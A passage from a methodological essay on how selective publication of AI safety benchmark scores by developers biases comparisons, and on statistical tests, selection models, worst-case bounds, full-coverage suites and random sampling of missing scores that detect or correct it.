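The cancellation can also fail when the systems withhold different shares of their results or when their residuals vary by different amounts. If A withholds its worst fifth of residuals and B its worst half, B gains a false lead of 2.2 points. If both withhold half but B's residuals have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, B gains 8.0 points and A gains 4.0. This is a problem for safety comparisons because the same publication rule inflates the more erratic system's score more.

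Using the same cut-off for both developers can also shrink a true lead. Suppose A's true average is 75 and B's is 70, and both developers publish only scores above 70. The cut-off removes more of B's low scores than A's. The available-case averages are then 84.6 and 82.6, so A's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.0. Averaging only the shared benchmarks gives a lead of about 4.3, which is closer to the true one.

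If every other developer publishes only positive residuals, a developer that publishes all its results looks 4.0 points worse than each equally good competitor. Evidence from Chatbot Arena that developers differ in how many private variants they test gives little reason to expect them to be equally selective in safety reporting.

### Why fitted models share the weakness

The additive model can correct for a developer reporting only easy tests, but not for one choosing which scores to report based on their residuals. If B publishes only scores with positive residuals, the fit raises B's level by 4.0 points and predicts the withheld scores about 8 points too high.

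Low-rank models and imputation methods can use more information, but most rest on a similar assumption about what remains unexplained. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, state it formally for a low-rank model:

E[ε | U, V, D] = 0

Here ε holds the residuals, U and V are the traits of the rows and columns, and D is the pattern of filled cells. Publication may depend on the traits in almost any way, and some cells may have no chance of being filled. But once the traits are taken into account, the average residual must not depend on which cells are filled. Agarwal and colleagues call this assumption "selection on latent factors" and describe it as "fundamentally untestable".

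In an opening simulation, their method stayed accurate when the chance of seeing a value depended on the value itself, while two standard methods with corrections for selection had larger errors. But the simulated tables contained no noise, so there were no residuals to select on. The test therefore doesn't show that the method stays accurate when a developer hides results that are worse than the traits predict.

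*Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that fits the scores and the pattern of gaps together. People tend to rate films they expect to like, so a missing rating is evidence of their taste. A similar model of benchmark scores might show that certain kinds of developers avoid jailbreak tests and that their systems tend to do badly on them. It can do this only through traits that show up across many cells. If a developer that usually reports such tests hides one unexpectedly bad result, the model cannot distinguish that gap from any other.

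The boundary between trait and residual depends on which other scores are in the table. If B is weak on jailbreak tests in general and has published several of them, an extra factor can capture that weakness and make part of the residual predictable. If such factors explained 16 of the 25 units of residual variance, and B still published only where its original residual was positive, the false lead would fall from 4.0 points to 1.4. But estimating those factors requires published jailbreak scores, and a developer that withholds one bad result may well withhold the others.

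## Detecting, correcting and bounding the effect of selective reporting

An analyst who suspects selective reporting can first check whether the missing scores look random. If jailbreak scores are missing completely at random (MCAR), systems without one should do about as well on every other benchmark as systems with one.

### Testing for MCAR

Little's 1988 test sorts the systems into groups that have scores on the same set of benchmarks. It then compares each group's average scores with estimates for the whole table:

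d² = Σ nⱼ(ȳⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀSⱼ⁻¹(ȳⱼ − μⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of systems in group j, ȳⱼ lists their average scores, and μⱼ and Sⱼ are maximum-likelihood estimates of the averages and the covariance matrix for the benchmarks on which the group has scores. If the scores are normal and MCAR, d² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large tables, so an unusually high value is evidence against MCAR.

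Suppose 60 systems have reasoning scores, with a standard deviation of 10, and 30 of them also have a jailbreak score. Those 30 average 74 on reasoning, and the other 30 average 66. Since only one column has gaps, the test reduces to comparing each group's average with the overall average of 70. This gives d² = 30 × 4²/10² + 30 × 4²/10² = 9.6, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

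This result rules out MCAR but doesn't show why scores are missing. An evaluator may have tested the best reasoners first, or developers may have hidden bad jailbreak scores that were more common among weak reasoners. The test can also miss harmful selection. If developers publish a jailbreak score only when it is higher than the reasoning score predicts, models with and without a published jailbreak score have the same average reasoning score, and the test won't detect the selection however large the table is.

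Bordino and Berrett (2024) report in *Tests of Missing Completely At Random based on sample covariance matrices* that Little doubted the test would work well unless the data were normal and the sample was very large. Their own test builds on the problem of impossible covariance matrices, which can also spoil pairwise deletion. Under MCAR, every group of systems is a random sample from the same population, so the groups' covariance matrices should fit together. If they differ by more than chance can explain, the scores are not MCAR.

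Their main example has three variables, and each case has only two of them. Suppose the correlation is ρ between jailbreak and reasoning scores in one group of systems, ρ between jailbreak and coding scores in a second, and −ρ between reasoning and coding scores in a third. If every score has variance 1, the variance of reasoning plus coding minus jailbreak would be 3 − 6ρ, which is negative when ρ is above 0.5.

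Bordino and Berrett measure the mismatch with an index from 0 to 1. The index is the smallest share of arbitrary correlations that, mixed into a mutually consistent set, gives the observed ones. At ρ = 0.6 it is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain the mismatch, they adjust the data so that the correlations are consistent, resample it many times, and count how often the index is at least as high as the observed value.

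This test works even if scores aren't normally distributed and no system has a complete set. It needs several systems with the same pattern of missing scores, and it only uses groups with more systems than benchmarks. In a sparse benchmark table, almost every system may have its own pattern, so an analyst could probably test only a few columns at a time. Small groups also make the result uncertain. If each correlation were computed from 20 systems, three correlations of magnitude 0.6 would exceed the limit by only about 1.2 standard errors.

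A table can pass both tests even if its scores are not missing completely at random (MCAR). Bordino and Berrett cite a 2023 proof that no test on the observed data can rule out MCAR if the score distributions in all the groups could have come from one population.

### Why the table can't separate MAR from MNAR

After rejecting MCAR, an analyst wants to know whether the scores are missing at random (MAR), which the standard methods can handle, or missing not at random (MNAR). *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* describes a strict version of MAR that an analyst can sometimes refute. Suppose every system has a reasoning score, but the jailbreak and bias columns both have gaps. The strict version is false if, among systems with equal reasoning scores and a published bias score, those that also published a jailbreak score do better on bias than those that didn't. Rubin's looser version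 could still hold, because developers might have decided whether to publish jailbreak scores by looking at published bias scores, but no result can confirm either version.

*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that for every MNAR model fitted to a table, there is a MAR model that fits the observed scores exactly as well.

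When only one column has gaps, an analyst can easily construct the MAR counterpart of an MNAR model. The counterpart keeps the MNAR model's publication rate and distribution of published scores at each level of the predictors. The only difference is the assumption that, at each level, unpublished scores follow the same distribution as published ones. Suppose 50 of 100 similar systems publish a jailbreak score, and these scores average 80. Under the MAR model, the other 50 also average 80. Under an MNAR model, they might average 60, making the average for all 100 systems 70.

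*Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) notes that stronger assumptions may separate MAR from MNAR, but that the data can't show whether those assumptions are true. For example, suppose the published jailbreak scores look like the upper half of a bell curve. If an analyst assumes that all the scores together follow a bell curve, it would seem that developers have hidden the lower half. But the full set of scores might have the same half-bell shape.

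### The Heckman selection model

James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, tries to correct for selective reporting by describing the scores and the decision to publish them together. It has two equations:

score: y = f(x) + ε

publication: the developer publishes y if g(w) + u > 0

Here f(x) is the score that the predictors x lead us to expect, and ε is the error, with standard deviation σ. The function g(w) describes how recorded facts w affect publication, and u covers everything else that affects it. Both errors are normal, u has variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is positive, developers tend to publish results that are better than the predictors suggest. Among published scores, the average is then

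f(x) + ρσλ, where λ = φ(g(w))/Φ(g(w))

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at g(w), and Φ is the area to the left of that point, which equals the probability of publication. λ is large when publication was unlikely. With σ = 5 and ρ = 0.6, published scores are on average 0.6 points too high when 90% of developers publish, 2.4 points too high when half do, and 3.5 points too high when 30% do.

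To fit the model in two steps, an analyst first runs a probit regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes) on all the systems to estimate the probability that each one's score is published. These probabilities give a λ for every published score. The analyst then regresses the published scores on the predictors and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f(x) without the selection bias.

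The second step works reliably only if w includes an instrument, a variable that affects publication but not the score. Suppose a testing company uses a lottery to give some developers free help with publishing jailbreak results. Winners publish 90% of the time and other developers 30%. The lottery can't make a system safer, so if winners' published scores are 2.9 points lower than other developers' at the same reasoning level, the difference must come from selection. Dividing 2.9 by the difference in λ between the two groups gives ρσ = 3, and the analyst can then remove the bias from both groups' scores.

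Without an instrument, λ depends on the same predictors as the score. λ is nearly linear over much of its range, so the regression can barely distinguish the effect of selection from the ordinary effect of reasoning. Only the slight curve in λ separates them, and the shape of that curve comes from assuming normal errors.

The difference was large in the simulations in Howe's *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). Howe generated 2,000 cases at a time, hid about half of the outcomes with a selection correlation of 0.9, and trained neural networks to predict the outcome. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true value for the kinds of case least likely to be observed.

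| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman model, fitted in two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman model, both equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

The 84.7% is misleading because fitting both equations together without an instrument gave unstable predictions, which made the intervals wide enough to include most true values. The predictions were off by an average of 0.58, more than the outcome's noise of 0.5, and the estimated selection correlation was 0.14 instead of 0.9.

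Howe also gave more weight to the kinds of case that were rarely observed, using their exact probabilities of being observed. Even with an instrument, only 43.1% of the resulting intervals contained the true value. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases, but the observed outcomes were still too high at each value of the predictors.

Howe then fitted the model to real benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a public archive of machine-learning results that closed in 2025. Each table covered the eight datasets with the most reported results for one task. The predictors were the dataset and a measure of ability based on a system's other results. The publication equation used the same predictors, so there was no instrument.

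In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated selection correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't determine it. The other estimates differed even in sign. For one pair of image datasets, ImageNet and ImageNet-ReaL, the correlation was 0.87, which would mean that researchers tended to report better results than their systems' ability predicted. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would mean that they tended to report worse ones. Howe calls the exercise "a methodological caution, not an estimate".

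Howe suggests conference and journal page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Page limits don't apply to system cards. A benchmark's release date is more promising, because a developer can't report a test that doesn't exist yet. But systems released before and after a benchmark may also differ in safety, so the analyst would have to adjust for each system's release date and assume that nothing else links the timing to the score.

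### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who can't defend any model of publication can still work out how much the missing scores could matter. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from the late 1980s. If a system has reported a share q of a suite's tests with an average of ȳ, and scores can range from L to U, its average over the whole suite must lie between

qȳ + (1 − q)L and qȳ + (1 − q)U

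Suppose system A reports all ten tests in a suite and averages 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, while system B reports only six of them and averages 90. B's average over all ten tests could be anywhere from 54, if it would have scored 0 on the other four, to 94, if it would have scored 100 on each. A's average falls within that range, so the published scores can't show which system is better.

The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the scores are missing. Repeating the six published tests would not narrow it, but running two of the missing four would halve it. If A also had gaps, the range for the difference between the two systems would be as wide as their separate ranges combined.

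The bounds also show what an analyst would need to assume about the missing scores to rank the systems. B's average equals A's if B's four missing scores average 65. If the analyst can defend a minimum of 50 for each, B's range narrows to 74 to 94, which still includes A's average. With a minimum above 65, B's average must be higher than A's.

A limit on the gap between the two systems may be easier to defend, because A's scores show how hard the missing tests are. Suppose A averages 86 on the six tests that B reported and 71 on the other four, for a suite average of 80. B leads by 4 points on the shared tests, so it falls behind overall only if it trails by more than 6 on the others. If the analyst can show that B is unlikely to trail by more than 5 points on those tests, B's suite average is probably at least 80.4, which ranks it first. If B could trail by 15 points, the lower bound is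 76.4 and the order remains unknown.

The published scores can't justify such a limit if the developer chose which ones to publish. Earlier cases in which an outside evaluator ran tests that a developer had left out would be better evidence, since they show how much worse the omitted results can be. The bounds also ignore random error in the published scores, so an analyst should widen them to allow for it.

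### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have argued that readers can sometimes conclude much more from a missing score. Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that if sellers can prove their products' quality at no cost, buyers should assume that a seller who offers no proof is selling the worst quality.

Suppose developers' jailbreak scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and readers assume that a system with no published score would get the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing it. The remaining systems average 25, so once readers realise this, every developer with a score above 25 publishes too. This repeats until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. An analyst who accepts this argument would fill every blank with a zero and give B the lower bound of 54.

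The argument assumes that every developer has a score, that readers know this, and that publishing does the developer no harm. If publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and their true average score is 10.

In a 1985 paper, Dye showed that some bad results can also stay hidden when readers can't tell whether a seller has any information to disclose. Suppose half of all developers have run the jailbreak test, and that whether they ran it is unrelated to how safe their systems are. In equilibrium, developers who scored below about 41 stay silent. Readers can't tell them apart from developers with untested systems, which average 50, so the silent group as a whole averages 41. A developer who scored 30 therefore looks better by publishing nothing. If readers knew that 90% of developers had run the test, the cut-off would fall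 to about 24.

Costly tests create this uncertainty, because readers can't tell whether a developer skipped a test to save money or hid a bad result. Dye's account seems to fit safety benchmarks better than the simpler argument, since developers of seven leading systems reported only 5 of 63 possible safety scores. Filling the other 58 cells with zeros would treat every unrun test as a terrible result. Readers could infer much more from a missing score if they knew which tests the developer had run.

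### Suites that run every system on every test

If an outside organisation runs the whole suite and publishes everything, developers can't choose which results to report. HELM Safety, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), comes close to this. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced the suite with five benchmarks and 24 systems. By version 1.17.0, 81 systems had scores on HarmBench, which tests whether systems refuse harmful requests, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. The lab's pages for three of the other tests, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*, also list 81 systems.

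The table below also shows how much a single missing result can matter. It uses scores for six systems from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), converted to a 0–100 scale.

| System | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 98.0 | 91.4 |
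| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 96.8 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47 | 96.5 | 86.6 |
| Grok-4 | 40 | 94.8 | 83.8 |

Every system except GPT-5 scores lowest on HarmBench. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's HarmBench score were missing, its average would rise by 6.6 points and come within half a point of Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on the same four tests. Comparing the two systems only on shared benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because that comparison would exclude HarmBench.

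The scores in a full table like this can also be used to narrow the bounds on an incomplete one. If Gemini's HarmBench score were missing, the worst-case range for its average would be 78.4 to 98.4, which includes Grok-4's average. The other five systems scored between 40 and 98 on HarmBench. If Gemini's score were also in that range, its average would be at least 86.4, which would rank it above Grok-4. An analyst would have to defend the assumption that the missing score is no lower than the lowest of the other five.

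HELM Safety still has gaps. The Future of Life Institute lists Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as not evaluated. HELM also entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that HELM's leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, so newer systems will have no scores. The average can also hide differences between the systems HELM Safety does cover, since Stanford HAI found that most systems from 2024 and 2025 scored between 90 and 98 overall.

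An analyst also can't simply copy a HELM result into another table. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that HELM gives models HarmBench's harmful requests directly, while the original benchmark wraps them in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic group MLCommons, grades systems on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. It prevents partial reporting by requiring an official test to include every prompt (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*), so a developer can't take only the sections where it expects to do well. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, which also makes it harder to train for.

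Developers can still avoid the official test altogether. They can first take a practice test that closely approximates it, whose results they can use internally but not publish under the MLCommons name. A developer that does badly on the practice test could then decide not to request the official one. Readers would face Dye's problem, because they wouldn't know whether the developer had taken the practice test.

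MLCommons discloses some of these decisions. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which gives MLCommons' French-language results, grades three systems and names three others that qualified but are missing, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. Their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked to be left out. Readers therefore know that these gaps were the providers' choice, but not whether the providers had seen a result first.

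Coverage is thin and partly out of date. The English results that MLCommons listed in September 2025 covered 15 systems, all from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, names only eight systems. Maple and colleagues selected ten open-weight systems by download numbers, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes, so developers had no say in which systems to include. Two of the ten dropped out because a hosting service changed what it offered, which probably had little to do with their safety. However, Maple and colleagues left closed systems for later versions, partly because their terms of service may prohibit this kind of attack.

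### Naming evaluations in advance

A developer can make its reporting more credible by publishing a list of evaluations before running them. The list should include the version of each benchmark, the settings, the number of variants the developer will test and the rule for choosing between them. The developer should also commit in the list to reporting every result or explaining why it is missing.

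Promising scores in advance addresses the uncertainty in Dye's argument. If a developer promises a StrongREJECT score and then publishes none, readers know it had planned to run the test. They can treat an unexplained gap as bad news, though a documented software failure would be less worrying.

A developer could still run the tests privately and then list only the ones its system did well on. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the list, or by adding new questions after the developer has finalized the system. Advance lists also can't fill the gap left by a system that is never released, unless the developer publishes the list before deciding whether to release it.

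MLCommons uses a version of this approach. Its benchmarking policy sets out in advance which systems it will include, and for the jailbreak test it gave developers 14 days' notice before publishing results. Because all eight systems had open weights, a developer could block publication only if the system's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of them did.

### Running a random sample of the empty cells

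An outside evaluator can estimate the average of the missing scores by measuring a random sample of them. This works even if the developer chose which results to hide.

Suppose B has published 24 of 40 benchmark scores, with an average of 82. A has published all 40 and averages 80 on both the 24 that B published and the 16 that it didn't, so the unpublished tests are no harder. B appears to be 2 points ahead. An evaluator draws 8 of B's 16 blanks at random, runs them, and gets an average of 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate for B over all 40 benchmarks is

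0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 70 = 77.2

The average of the eight sampled scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, after adjusting for the sample covering half of the blanks. The blanks make up 40% of the suite, so the standard error of B's overall average is 1.0. Its 95% confidence interval is about 74.8 to 79.6, which puts B behind A. Before the evaluator ran the sample, the worst-case bounds were 49.2 and 89.2.

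Eight runs have narrowed the range from 40 points to about 5. Comparing B with A on the same eight benchmarks could narrow it further. If the two systems' scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.45.

The same sample can be used to test for MNAR. *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) combines the original scores with the recovered ones and uses a regression to predict which were missing at first. Here the predictors would be A's score and B's score on each benchmark. If, after adjusting for A's score, B's score still helps predict which cells were blank, the gaps are MNAR. With logistic regression, recovering only some of the blanks changes the intercept but leaves the other coefficients correct, provided that the logistic formula is right and the choice of which blanks to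 recover doesn't depend on the unseen scores.

Noonan and colleagues point out that a small random sample of blanks may be spread too thinly across predictor values to detect MNAR. They show how to sample at random from only the blanks with particular predictor values, such as benchmarks where A scored within a certain range. This can make the test more powerful, but if some blanks have no chance of selection, the sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate of B's average. An evaluator who wants both a more powerful test and an unbiased estimate should give every blank some chance of selection and weight the results to account for unequal chances.

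The evaluator should draw the sample after the developer has published its scores, and use the same benchmark versions and settings as the developer. If developers know this will happen, they also have less reason to hide a bad result. In the example, each hidden score has a 50% chance of being revealed anyway.

The evaluator needs access to the system for every cell in the sample. If B's developer blocked two of the eight runs, those two would represent a quarter of the blanks, or 10% of the suite. The evaluator could apply worst-case bounds to that 10%, which would widen the range by 10 points, compared with 40 if the evaluator had run nothing.
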